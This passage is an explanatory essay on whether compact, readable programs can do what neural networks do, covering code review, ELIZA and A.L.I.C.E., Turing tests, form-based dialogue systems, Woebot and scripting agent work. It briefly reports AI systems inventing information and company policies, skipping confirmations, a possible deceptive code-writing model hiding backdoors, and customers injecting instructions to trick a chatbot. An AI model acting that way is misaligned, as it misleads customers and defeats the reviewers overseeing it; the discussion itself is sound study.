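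Reading code is also less reliable when its author wants to hide something. One commenter on the constructability post cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write malicious code that looks harmless or, at worst, seems to contain an innocent mistake. The commenter concluded that fully guarding against malicious code requires guarding against all bugs. Segerie and Gédéon assume for now that they can neglect "deep deception" by the model that writes the code. They think people overestimate this danger, but without that assumption their plan would need a much stricter review.

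Human review has not kept pace as models write more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. The engineers reached the target ten months later. By then the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

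The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Over the same period, the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent, and the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

The company's code didn't get noticeably worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but warn that such measures miss many defects. A hidden backdoor, for instance, wouldn't affect them until someone found it.

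Software companies disagree about how much human code review they still need. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the bottleneck and another that wants humans to remain accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, tells its AI agents that humans must not review code. This may make sense for a company that can test its products thoroughly. But if models both write and review the program, people lose the independent check that was the reason for wanting a readable program.

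AI reviewers could still help. When a model points to a suspicious line, a person can check that line without trusting the model. Segerie and Gédéon count on this kind of help for code too long to audit by hand. But when the model reports that it found nothing, a person can't check the report in the same way.

### If no readable program exists

If a program long enough to do the job is too long for reviewers to read, researchers might prefer to leave the network as it is and work out how it functions. Skalse thinks this must also fail if no readable program can do the job. If researchers could fully explain a network that does a chief executive's work, they could write their explanation down as a readable program that does the same work.

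A commenter turned this into an argument for the plan. Explaining a network requires a readable account of that particular network, whereas Skalse's plan accepts any readable program that does the task. Anyone who solves the first problem has also solved the second, so writing a program should be no harder than explaining the network, and it might be much easier. For example, a chess programmer can use an ordinary search algorithm instead of working out how a network chooses moves without one.

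The argument holds for explanations detailed enough to run as programs, but not for every explanation that would help a person understand a network. For example, researchers might explain part of a network by saying that it detects sarcasm. A person would understand this, but a computer couldn't run it, because the explanation relies on the reader to know what sarcasm is. To turn it into a program, the researchers would have to describe every pattern that this part responds to, and the description could be as long as the weights it replaced.

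Even in its strict form, the argument shows only that writing a program and explaining a network face the same obstacle. If the shortest adequate program for conversation has 40 million lines, a complete explanation of a network that converses equally well can't be shorter. That is a reason not to expect complete explanations of language models, but it doesn't show that a readable program exists.

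Safety may not require a complete explanation, however. To explain a system f completely, researchers have to account for its output f(x) for every input x. To show that it never does something forbidden, they only need to establish that

f(x) ∉ B for every x,

where B is the set of forbidden outputs. How hard this is depends on the property more than on the program's length. If all the output of a 40-million-line program has to pass through one function that blocks anything outside a list of approved sentences, reviewers need to check the function, the list and the absence of any way around them. They can ignore how the program chooses among the sentences.

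Programmers can also make a program's properties easier to check by restricting how they write code. One set of rules from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory requires nearly every loop to have a limit on its repetitions that a checking tool can confirm. The tool can then rule out endless loops in a very long program without anyone reading it.

This works because a computer can recognise a loop or a sentence on a list. Defining the set of all replies that recommend homeopathy is much harder. A filter that blocks the word "homeopathy" would miss "My aunt swears by arnica, the more diluted the better". Recognising that as a recommendation takes some of the same understanding of language that made the original program so long. A second network could screen the replies and would probably catch most recommendations, but the guarantee would then depend on a network that nobody can read.

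## Why rule-based chatbots fail in open conversation

Programmers have written readable programs for open conversation since the 1960s. Several of these chatbots were short enough for a small team to check in full, so they are a direct test of how well a compact program can hold a conversation.

### How ELIZA turned a sentence into a reply

The best-known early chatbot, ELIZA, imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum (1966) describes how it built each reply. The program scanned a sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a list of ranked keywords. It then tried the patterns for the highest-ranked keyword it had found until one fit. That pattern split the sentence into parts, and a rule combined some of them with a stock phrase.

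For "It seems that you hate me", the keyword is "you" and the pattern is

(0 YOU 0 ME)

where 0 stands for any number of words. This gives four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The rule for the reply is

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

where 3 stands for the third part, so ELIZA answers "What makes you think I hate you". The rule ignores what the words between "you" and "me" mean. It would answer "I loved the film you lent me" with "What makes you think I lent you".

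If ELIZA finds no keyword, it prints a remark that would fit almost anything or returns to something the user said earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend mentioned at the start. The question sounds perceptive, but ELIZA produced it because it had no rule for "Bullies".

Weizenbaum made ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users make the same assumption, and so supply the understanding that the program lacks. The same reply would seem odd from a friend or a travel agent. The therapist role makes vague replies acceptable whatever the user says, which removes much of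 the difficulty of open conversation.

### Six messages about a brother

Suppose a woman chats with a slightly improved ELIZA that is meant to be a friend. The program replaces "he" with the last male relative she mentioned.

A user begins with "My brother had a row with his landlord". The program detects the word "brother" and replies "Tell me more about your brother", which is a reasonable reply.

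Her second message is "He wants him out by Friday". The program replies "Why does your brother want him out by Friday?", but "he" is the landlord. Matching "he" to the last man mentioned of any kind would correct this reply, but it would fail on "He wants to stay until Friday", where "he" is her brother. Handling both sentences requires knowing that landlords make tenants leave and tenants want to stay.

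She corrects the program with "No, the landlord". A rule for messages that begin with "no" produces "Why not?" Her message leaves out most of a sentence, and to fill in the rest, the program would have to work out that "the landlord" replaces "your brother" in its own last question, and that the brother is therefore the one who has to leave.

Next she writes "I've no idea what his rights are", and the program replies "How long have you had no idea what his rights are?" She was indirectly asking what those rights are. A programmer could add a rule that treats "I've no idea" as a question, but "I've no idea what he sees in her" usually isn't one. Even after recognising the request, the program would need the second message to identify which rights she means, and its answer would have to take into account where her brother lives.

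Her fifth message is "Anyway, driving test tomorrow". No rule matches, so the program returns to an earlier subject and outputs "Does that have anything to do with your brother?" This failure looks easy to fix, since "anyway" often marks a change of topic. A new rule could clear the old subject when a message contains that word.

Then she adds, "He failed his twice." She probably means that her brother failed his driving test twice, but the new rule has just deleted her brother from the program's memory. A better fix would have to track everyone she has mentioned and account for the fact that people are more likely to hear about a brother's driving tests than a landlord's. It would also help if the program could infer that she may be nervous about her own test.

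### Forty thousand patterns

An invented exchange can't show how often such messages occur. Richard Wallace, who created the chatbot A.L.I.C.E., thought they were fairly rare. In *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E.*, he claims that most casual conversation is "stateless", meaning that each reply depends only on the message just before it. As a teenager with no interest in sport, he answered "Did you see the game last night?" with "No, who won?", and people accepted the answer.

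A.L.I.C.E. had about 41,000 *categories*, each pairing a pattern with a reply, while ELIZA had about 200. Many categories only reword the input. "Howdy" leads to the same reply as "Hello", and "Do you know who Socrates is?" becomes "Who is Socrates?" A category can also depend on the program's last sentence. If the program asks "Do you like movies?" and the user answers "Yes", the program replies "What is your favorite movie?"

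Wallace chose which categories to add by reading records of real conversations and looking for messages that had matched only a general pattern. He started with the most common ones, following Zipf's law. A.L.I.C.E. won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the most human-seeming program, in 2000 and 2001.

The program was also readable. If every category took four lines, as Wallace's simplest ones do, it would have about 164,000 lines. Five people each reading 300 lines an hour for four hours a day could finish in under six weeks.

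*Approximating Life*, a profile on the Media Awareness Project's site, reports that Wallace thought a few thousand statements made up most of everyday conversation. He estimated that about 40,000 replies would cover all common remarks and many unusual ones. In an interview with Slashdot, he said almost everything people said to A.L.I.C.E. fell into about 45,000 categories.

Wallace had some evidence for this. About 2,000 words accounted for 95 percent of the first words that people typed, and each first word had, on average, just under two different second words in his records. The psychologist Steven Pinker had assumed about ten choices for every word, which gives 10^20 sentences of up to 20 words. But Wallace's average probably makes language look more predictable than it is, because a first word that occurs only once in the records can have only one second word there, however many can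 follow it in English.

In a comment under Andrew Stern's blog post *CAN YOU SPEAK ABOUT* (2005), Wallace wrote that 2 to 5 percent of inputs, depending on the chatbot, matched none of his patterns except the one that accepts any input.

But a pattern can match a message without leading to a good reply. A.L.I.C.E. answered any message that began "I need help" with "Can you ask for help in the form of a question?" Wallace points out that this reply works for both "I need help installing Linux" and "I need help with my marriage". It may well prompt a clearer message, but it doesn't help with either problem. Wallace's figure includes such matches, so it doesn't measure coverage.

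More specific patterns would allow better replies but match fewer messages. *EL LEGADO DE ALAN TURING / THE LEGACY OF ALAN TURING* describes this trade-off in ChatScript, another language for writing chatbots, where a pattern that is too general sometimes matches the wrong message and one that is too specific misses messages it should match. Game Developer gives an example of an overly general pattern in the language Wallace designed for A.L.I.C.E. The pattern matches "My name is" followed by anything, which works when the user gives the name Roger Rabbit. But when a user types "My name is Bob, because I was named after my father", the program replies that it's good to meet "Bob, because I was named after my father".

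Records of conversations with A.L.I.C.E. also may not reliably show what people would say to a better program. Stern, who had worked on the conversational game Façade, expected deeper conversations to bring all kinds of new inputs. Wallace agreed that inputs depend on the chatbot, noting that "Who is Dr Richard Wallace" was one of A.L.I.C.E.'s most frequent patterns, but he still thought that thousands of inputs were common to all chatbots. That is plausible, but people who notice that a program forgets what they said probably stop referring back to it. Their messages would then make conversation seem less dependent on earlier messages than it is between people.

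Chatbot writers went beyond 40,000 categories. A 2008 note in SWI-Prolog's documentation describes an enlarged copy of A.L.I.C.E. with more than 180,000. Its owner believed "the bigger, the better!", but the note gives no measurements, so the extra categories may have added little coverage.

Context multiplies the number of cases. If a reply could depend on the last two messages, and each fell into one of 41,000 categories, there would be about 1.7 billion pairs. Most pairs don't need their own reply, and A.L.I.C.E. handled some of those that do well. Its author knew every question the program could ask, so he could prepare for a "yes" to each one. Preparing is much harder when the user leads the conversation. The message about failing twice depends on the message just before it and another five messages back, and a program has to understand the conversation to know which earlier messages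 matter.

A programmer might avoid the 1.7 billion pairs by having the program first rewrite each message as a complete sentence, but this would only move the difficulty to the rewriting step. That step would have to turn "He failed his twice" into "My brother failed his driving test twice" before ordinary patterns could match the message, and to do so it would need the knowledge about landlords, brothers and driving tests.

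### Making sense and being specific

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) compared hand-written chatbots with neural networks. They had built one of the networks, Meena, at Google and trained its 2.6 billion parameters on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Judges read each reply in its conversation and decided whether it made sense and, if so, whether it was specific. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would suit dozens of other remarks.

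The hand-written chatbot in the comparison was Mitsuku, a five-time winner of the Loebner Prize. Volunteers at Google had 100 conversations with it about whatever they liked. The judges found 72 percent of its replies sensible and 40 percent specific, compared with 97 and 75 percent for people talking to one another. The average of the two measures was 56 percent for Mitsuku, 79 percent for the full version of Meena and 86 percent for people.

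Mitsuku's 72 percent for sensible replies is less impressive than it sounds, because a program can evidently make sense most of the time without using the content of the user's messages. Adiwardana and colleagues also wrote a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". On a fixed set of conversations, judges found 70 percent of its replies sensible and none specific. The two programs faced different messages, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Mitsuku's specific replies are better evidence that its rules could do more than this simple program.

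The shortest conversations in the test had seven replies from the chatbot. If failures were independent, Mitsuku would give seven sensible replies in a row about 10 percent of the time, and a person would do so about 81 percent of the time.

The comparison probably wasn't entirely fair to Mitsuku. The volunteers used the version on its website, not the one that competed for the Loebner Prize. They also knew whether they were talking to a chatbot, and people sometimes say strange things to chatbots to test them. Not every neural network scored higher than Mitsuku. DialoGPT, a smaller one with 762 million parameters, averaged 48 percent, which was lower.

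Other chatbots of the period relied on complex frameworks, such as a dialogue manager with rule-based or search components. Adiwardana and colleagues give the example of Gunrock, an entrant in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition for conversational programs. Meena's results suggested that a large network could manage without such components, which had been an open question. Versions of the network that were better at predicting what people would say next also gave more sensible and specific replies, though nobody had written rules for either quality.

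### When ELIZA beat a language model

ELIZA has done surprisingly well in some Turing tests, in which judges try to tell people from programs by exchanging typed messages. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) had each judge talk to either a person or a program for up to five minutes and decide which it was. They analysed 4,730 of these conversations.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used a harder design. Each judge talked with a person and a program at the same time and had to pick the person. Jones and Bergen ran 1,023 games in total, first with undergraduates and then with paid online participants. If judges couldn't tell a program from a person, they would pick the program half the time.

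| Test | Program or person | How often judges thought it was human |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, one conversation | ELIZA | 22% |
| | GPT-3.5, best instructions | 20% |
| | GPT-4, best instructions | 50% |
| | People | 66% |
| 2025, two conversations | ELIZA | 23% |
| | GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 21% |
| | GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 36% |
| | GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |

ELIZA matched GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with a few hundred rules, but this is weak evidence that a compact program can handle open conversation. The margins were tiny, with ELIZA leading GPT-4o by two or three games in the 2025 test. The judges' reasons for their verdicts weaken the argument more than the small margins do.

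Some judges in 2023 thought ELIZA was "too bad" to be a current AI model. Jones and Bergen add that it lacked the long, helpful replies people expected from a language model, and that its cautious replies avoided obvious factual errors. In 2025, one judge chose ELIZA as the human because "I don't think AI would be so rude". These judges were influenced by how ELIZA differed from their idea of how AI talks, not by any sign that it understood them.

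GPT-4.5's results also depended heavily on style. Its score rose from 36 to 73 percent when it was instructed to play an introverted 19-year-old who usually answers in fewer than five words, leaves out full stops and doesn't know much about the world. GPT-4o never received these instructions, so its 21 percent is weak evidence of how well it could have imitated a person.

The conversations were also short, with a median of eight messages, and 61 percent of the games included small talk. A participant that says little has few chances to misunderstand a pronoun or forget a brother mentioned earlier. Judges were most accurate when they said something strange or tried a known trick for making language models misbehave, but few did. The games did not measure whether replies were useful to the people who received them.

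Jones and Bergen argue that a program can't pass the three-way test by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person each time. ELIZA won 31 of 133 games, so tricks sometimes work, but both groups of judges still identified the person significantly more often than chance when the other choice was ELIZA.

The 2025 test does show one relevant advantage of a language model, since a short character description in ordinary English changed GPT-4.5's whole manner of speaking. ELIZA can change character too, because Weizenbaum kept its script separate from the rest of the program so that people could write new ones. But someone has to write each new script keyword by keyword and work out in advance what the character would say.

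## Narrow conversations that do run on flows and templates

A program that books train tickets has a narrower task than ELIZA, which had to reply to anything a person might type. The booking program only has to collect a few details, such as where and when the passenger is going, and it can return to those questions whenever the conversation goes off topic. Companies have run conversations like this on readable code for decades.

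### Asking for the next missing field

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace the method to GUS, a travel-planning program that Daniel Bobrow and colleagues described in 1977. GUS used a *frame*, a form with a blank field, or *slot*, for each piece of information the program needed. In a typical frame for flights, each slot accepts one type of value, such as a city or a date, and has its own question, such as "What city are you leaving from?" Amazon's voice assistant Alexa later used roughly the same design.

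Even a short form can be in a great many states. Suppose it has ten slots, and each one is empty, filled, or filled and confirmed by the customer. That makes 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. Nobody has to write a reply for each, because three instructions, tried in order, cover them all:

1. If a slot is empty, ask the question for the first empty one.
2. If a slot is filled but unconfirmed, read its value back and ask whether it is right.
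3. Otherwise, make the booking.

Every useful answer fills or confirms at least one slot, so a customer who never changes her mind gets her booking after at most 20 useful answers. As with sorting, a reviewer can prove this without checking each combination.

The program doesn't need a plan for the order of the answers either, although a customer could supply ten facts in 3.6 million orders. Many commercial tools have instead required developers to draw a tree of possible turns and replies. The number of paths through such a tree grows exponentially, as Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets*.

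Flows and templates work only if the conversation has a goal that can be completed, such as making a booking, and someone knows in advance which facts that goal requires. Customers whose case doesn't fit the form also need a safe way out, usually a transfer to a member of staff. None of these conditions held for the woman who wrote about her brother and his landlord, because she had no stated goal, no form lists what a friend needs to know, and a friend can't hand the conversation over to someone else.

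A form also makes people's words easier to interpret. "No, the landlord" was hard for a chatbot because the reply could have corrected almost anything. If a program has just asked for a travel date, "No, the 14th" almost certainly corrects the date.

### Changing a delivery address

Suppose a customer of an online shop types "I've moved, so can you send the blender to 14 Mill Lane instead?" The shop's program could handle this with a short flow:

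```
change_address:
  collect order
  collect street
  collect postcode
  if the parcel has left the warehouse: hand over to staff
  collect confirmation
  if the answer is yes: change the address
```

The program first translates the sentence into three commands, which start this flow, set the order to the blender and set the street to 14 Mill Lane. The code then works down the list. The first two slots are full and the postcode is missing, so it takes the template "What's the postcode for {street}?", fills in the street and sends the question. Once the customer answers, the code looks up the parcel. If the parcel is still in the warehouse, the code uses a second template to repeat the full address and ask her to confirm it. If she says yes, the code changes the address.

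| Part of the process | Can reviewers check every case? |
|---|---|
| Translating the customer's words into commands | No, because she can phrase the request in endless ways |
| Choosing the next step | Yes |
| Wording the reply | Yes, apart from the text that fills the gap |
| Deciding whether to change the address | Yes |

The three slots for the order, street and postcode can each be empty or full, the confirmation can be missing, yes or no, and the parcel can be in the warehouse or shipped. That makes 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 states. A test can run the code on all of them in a fraction of a second and check that the address changes in exactly one, where every slot is full, the confirmation is yes and the parcel is still in the warehouse.

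This guarantee covers only the commands, which may not match what the customer meant. If the program misreads 14 as 40 and she skims the confirmation question, the blender goes to the wrong house. The program also has to interpret her reply, since she might write "Yes, but not before Friday".

### A model interprets and code decides

Before LLMs, most commercial systems interpreted messages by sorting each one into a fixed list of *intents*, such as "block card" or "replace card". *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes three problems with this approach. A customer who writes "I lost my wallet" might need either of those services or several others. The same words get the same intent regardless of what was said earlier in the conversation. Developers also struggle to keep track of the list once it has several hundred intents.

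CALM, a system built by Bocklisch and colleagues at the chatbot software company Rasa, uses an LLM to interpret what customers say. The model reads the conversation so far and descriptions of the available flows, then writes one or more commands from a list of seven. These can start or cancel a flow, fill a slot, make small talk, look up an answer, ask the customer to clarify, or hand over to a person. For example, if a customer answers "sadly" to the question "Are you traveling in economy class?", the model fills the slot with "true". Ordinary code then runs the flow, and templates supply the replies. Developers can have a model rephrase the templates to fit the conversation, but Bocklisch and colleagues warn that this may change their meaning.

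The model has no command for rewriting a flow, so Bocklisch and colleagues conclude that a malicious customer can't override the company's rules by putting instructions in a message. That seems right for the rules themselves, but a customer might still trick the model into starting the wrong flow or entering a false value. The code therefore has to check anything that matters, such as whether the account belongs to the customer.

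With GPT-4 as its model, CALM passed 68 of 71 scripted conversations with a bank's assistant, while a version that used intents passed 34. The CALM version needed 1,169 lines of code and data, compared with 1,713 for the other. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer could read it in about four hours, not counting Rasa's own software and GPT-4. Rasa built both versions using the test conversations as a guide. The conversations varied what customers did more than how they phrased it, so the results show little about how either version handles unusual wording.

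The test also did not include an LLM that ran the whole conversation itself. Joshi and colleagues compared such an LLM with their own system, Genie. A developer gives Genie a worksheet, a form whose fields can depend on earlier answers. A model translates the user's words into updates to the form. Code then selects the next step, such as reporting a result, confirming a value or asking for the first missing field, and the model puts that step into words. The LLM in the comparison was GPT-4 Turbo, which could search the same data and call functions to complete the task, but selected each next step itself. Sixty-two people each tried one of the two systems on a single task.

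| Task | Completed with Genie | Completed with GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Reserving a restaurant table | 92% | 55% |
| Submitting a university support ticket | 80% | 0% |
| Enrolling in courses | 80% | 10% |
| All tasks | 83% | 22% |

GPT-4 Turbo invented information in 16 of 31 conversations. It also submitted forms too early and skipped confirmations, both of which a few lines of code can prevent. It followed the developers' instructions less and less as a conversation went on, while Genie's accuracy fell only slightly. About ten people used each system on each task, so the individual percentages are rough, but the overall gap is very large. The gap may be smaller with newer models, since GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023 and later models are probably better at following long instructions.

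Companies that let a model determine the content of replies to customers have had some public failures. Joshi and colleagues mention a Canadian airline that was held liable for its chatbot's misleading travel advice, and an AI support agent for the programming tool Cursor that made up company policies in 2025. Fixed templates prevent new policies from being made up during a conversation, although the templates themselves can be outdated.

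CALM and Genie both call a large network, so neither is a compact program. But a small team can check the part that determines whether money moves or an address changes.

### Digressions, double requests and cases outside the form

People often don't answer the question a program has just asked. If the shop's program asks for a postcode and the customer writes "Will that cost extra?", a simple script may treat her question as an invalid postcode and ask again. CALM puts the address flow on hold, answers her, and then returns to the postcode. It keeps its flows in a stack, a list in which the most recently started flow must finish before the one beneath it continues.

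CALM also has ready-made patterns for corrections, cancellations and unclear requests. They work in every flow because they depend only on which slots are filled and which flow is active. A developer who writes a flow for lost parcels therefore doesn't have to plan for customers who change their minds halfway through.

Two requests in one message are a problem for a program that assigns each message a single intent. Bocklisch and colleagues give the example of a customer who is transferring money and writes "Actually I meant $45. Also what's my balance?" Their model translates this into two commands, one to correct the amount and one to start the balance flow.

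Requests that don't fit the form are harder to handle. Suppose the customer wants her blender to go to her sister's house if it arrives before the 14th, and to Mill Lane otherwise. The form has room for only one address and no dates. Ideally, the model would transfer her to a person. But it might enter the sister's address and drop the condition, and the rest of the flow would process the wrong request without raising an error. The confirmation question gives her a chance to notice the mistake.

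The developer could add slots for a second address and a date. This takes much less work than adding branches to a tree, because the instruction to ask for the next missing field still applies. But someone has to think of each kind of exception or wait for a customer to bring it up, as XCON's developers did with unusual orders. A company can stop adding slots when the remaining requests are rare enough for its staff to handle.

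A conversation can stall even when the request fits the form. In Genie's support-ticket task, about a fifth of the interpretation errors arose because a user refused to provide required information and the program couldn't continue. Genie also did slightly worse on this task, which had seven worksheets, than on restaurant reservations, which had two.

### Programs that turn facts into sentences

People wrote the flows and templates in these systems. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2024) had an LLM write the program instead, which is Skalse's proposal on a small scale. The program turned database entries into text. For example, it might turn the entries (Mozart, birthplace, Vienna) and (Mozart, birth year, 1756) into "Mozart was born in 1756 in Vienna."

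The LLM, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, received sets of entries and sentences people had written about them. For each new combination of relations, such as birthplace and birth year, it wrote a short rule in Python. If the rule's output differed too much from the human sentence, the LLM had to correct the rule. The finished program ran without the LLM.

Warczyński and colleagues compared this program with Llama 3 writing the sentences directly and with BART, a smaller network they had trained on the same examples. BLEU measures how closely a text's wording matches human-written versions. Experts also checked 75 outputs from each system for facts that were not in the data.

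| System | BLEU score | Outputs with invented facts | Time for the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program written by Llama 3 | 42.5 | 13% | 3 seconds |
| Llama 3 | 38.3 | 7% | 6,360 seconds |
| BART | 53.3 | 33% | 249 seconds |

The program was by far the fastest, even though it ran on an ordinary processor while the networks used a graphics card. It invented facts more often than Llama 3 did, but a programmer needed only about three minutes to correct each of five examples.

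The program was also far from compact. The LLM wrote 3,408 rules from the examples and then about 110,000 more for other combinations of relations that seemed likely to occur together. If five lines per rule is typical, the whole program has more than half a million lines. The extra rules hardly changed the scores, probably because the test used the same subject areas as the training examples.

Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, made the programs much shorter. They assigned different jobs to LLMs, such as designing the program, writing its functions, inventing test cases and diagnosing failures. The resulting programs typically group the facts by subject, turn each group into a clause and then build a sentence, so they don't need a separate rule for every combination. Sixteen programs, averaging 168 lines each, covered the same data as the earlier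 113,000 rules. One person could read the total of about 2,700 lines in nine hours.

Experts found no invented facts in 100 outputs from programs written by GPT-4.1, compared with 5 percent of outputs from Llama 3.3 and 40 percent from BART. Finding none in a sample of 100 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, and an LLM that judged the full test set found unsupported facts in about 3 percent of the programs' outputs. The code was easy to follow. Two software engineers asked to find the line that produced a highlighted word succeeded every time, in 9.6 seconds on average.

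However, the programs' output was less fluent than Llama 3.3's. On three other test sets, the LLM judge rated 52 to 74 percent of the programs' outputs as grammatical, compared with 82 to 98 percent for Llama 3.3. Some programs also failed when dates were in an unfamiliar format.

Lango and Dušek provide good evidence that Skalse's plan can work. But the programs' input is a list of facts whose relations are known in advance, so they never have to interpret a sentence like "I've felt rotten since Tuesday".

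### Woebot

Parts of therapy follow fixed steps, so they can be scripted. In one exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a person writes down a negative thought, identifies what is distorted about it, and replaces it with a more balanced one. The chatbot Woebot, launched in 2017, led people through exercises like this.

Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, describe the original Woebot as a decision tree with suggested answers. At certain points, it chose the next branch by applying language processing to what people typed. It told users it was more like a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than a person.

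Researchers randomly assigned 70 students to two weeks with the chatbot Woebot or an e-book about depression. Symptoms of depression fell more in the Woebot group, by a moderate 0.44 standard deviations, but anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial was small, the students knew which treatment they were getting, and one of the researchers, Alison Darcy, had founded the company behind Woebot. The review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* cites a later trial in which four weeks of Woebot reduced depression about as well as clinician-led group CBT.

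When Fitzpatrick and colleagues asked the Woebot group about the worst part of the experience, ten people mentioned that Woebot failed to understand some answers or was confused by unexpected ones, and four mentioned conversations that went in loops. So the script helped people even though it had the usual weaknesses of a decision tree.

The company later compared a scripted Woebot with one that used an LLM. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025), Campellone, Flom and colleagues randomly assigned 160 adults to use one of the two versions for two weeks. Both versions offered the same exercises. In the LLM version, filters screened each message before it reached the model and each reply before it reached the user.

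People were about equally satisfied with the LLM and scripted versions and felt a similar bond with them. When the LLM described users' problems back to them, they agreed with the description 98 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the script. Staff reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found no diagnoses, medical advice or offensive language. But when one user wrote only that they were feeling hungover, the model replied that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories". With a script, someone could have removed that sentence before any user saw it.

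The trial was too small to establish differences between the versions, and all of its authors worked for the company. Campellone and colleagues did not report whether either version reduced depression or anxiety, so it is unclear whether the more accurate descriptions helped anyone recover.

*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies of chatbots' effects on depression and anxiety. Rule-based chatbots reduced depression slightly, by 0.27 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.51). The estimate for LLM-based chatbots was higher, at 0.41, but its interval ran from −0.73 to 1.55, which includes both serious harm and a very large benefit. Neither kind had a significant effect on anxiety. These results can't show which kind works better.

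Woebot shut down its app on June 30, 2025, a closure that HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) had reported in April. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given a special designation to another of the company's products, for postpartum depression. Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, presents the closure as a conflict between FDA regulation and business needs, and reports that Darcy blamed cost among other difficulties. In STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025), Darcy also says that AI is moving faster than the FDA can regulate it. Industry experts cited by New Atlas pointed to how hard it is to provide effective mental health care and handle safety problems online.

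The script's limited conversation is not among these explanations, so the closure is weak evidence against scripted therapy. Newer technology doesn't remove the safety problems either. *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that Joe Braidwood closed his app, Yara AI, because he had decided it was too dangerous.

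## How much of an agent's work can be turned into fixed code

Narrow conversations can run on flows and forms because someone worked out in advance what the program had to ask. Nobody has done that for most of the tasks people give to an *agent*, a language model that chooses its own actions in a loop, using tools and reading their results. But software can record everything an agent does, and many tasks recur, so a developer could try to turn the recordings into a program that does the same job without the model.

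### What a recording leaves out

Suppose a manager asks an agent to book a room for Thursday's budget meeting. The agent opens the calendar, finds six people on the invitation, searches for free rooms with six seats, books Room 4 and emails everyone. A script that replayed a recording of these actions a week later would try to book Room 4 for a day that had passed. To write a program that works for other meetings, a developer has to work out that the day came from the request, the number six from the calendar and the room from the search. The recording doesn't show why the agent chose Room 4, which may have been the first result, the nearest room or the only one with a projector.

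More recordings would help settle that, but they can't show what to do in a situation that none of them contains. If every recorded search found a free room, the developer has no example of what to do when all the rooms are taken. The agent could look for another time, split the group or ask the manager, but a program built from the recordings would have no instructions for doing any of these.

Websites and apps also change. If the booking site moves its "Book" button into a menu, a script that clicks on a fixed spot will miss it, but an agent can read the new page and look for the button.

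Sometimes the goal becomes clear only halfway through. The agent might report that the only free room is across town, and the manager might answer, "I'm not dragging everyone over there." She probably wants a video call, though she may want to postpone. The agent then creates a video link, and that step is recorded. To reproduce it, a program would have to ask the manager at the right moment and interpret whatever she said, which is as hard as handling any other open conversation.

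### Office scripts that click and type

Companies ran into missing branches and changing screens with *robotic process automation* long before they had language models. This software does office work by following fixed rules about what to click and type. For *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models*, Wornow, Narayan and colleagues (2024) interviewed managers at a hospital and at a large company that sells to other businesses about using it.

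The hospital spent about 18 months developing and deploying a script for part of its billing work. The script could handle only two tasks, for one insurer and one department, and saved about a fifth of one employee's time. Quarterly updates to the patient record system and constant changes to insurers' websites kept breaking it. The hospital eventually had to build a custom connection to make the script more reliable.

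The company paid the software vendor $150,000 and consultants $100,000 to automate one kind of invoice processing. The script took a year to deploy. At first it was right only 60 percent of the time, and it took another six months to reach 95 percent. Two full-time employees monitored it because one wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

Even so, five people using the script could do work that had taken 20. Fixed code can evidently be very useful for a task that recurs often enough. But the company thought only about half of the other tasks it wanted to automate were feasible, and neither organisation extended the software to more tasks.

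These two cases are based on interviews, and Wornow and colleagues were proposing a competing system in which GPT-4 reads the screen and chooses each action. Their system completed 40 percent of 30 web tasks with written instructions and 17 percent without them, so in 2024 the flexible alternative was less reliable than the scripts. They attribute the scripts' problems to the difficulty of turning employees' unspoken know-how into rules. An LLM could now write and repair such scripts much more cheaply, but it would still have to detect each change to a website, preferably before the script entered data in the wrong field.

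### Steps that gave the same answer twice

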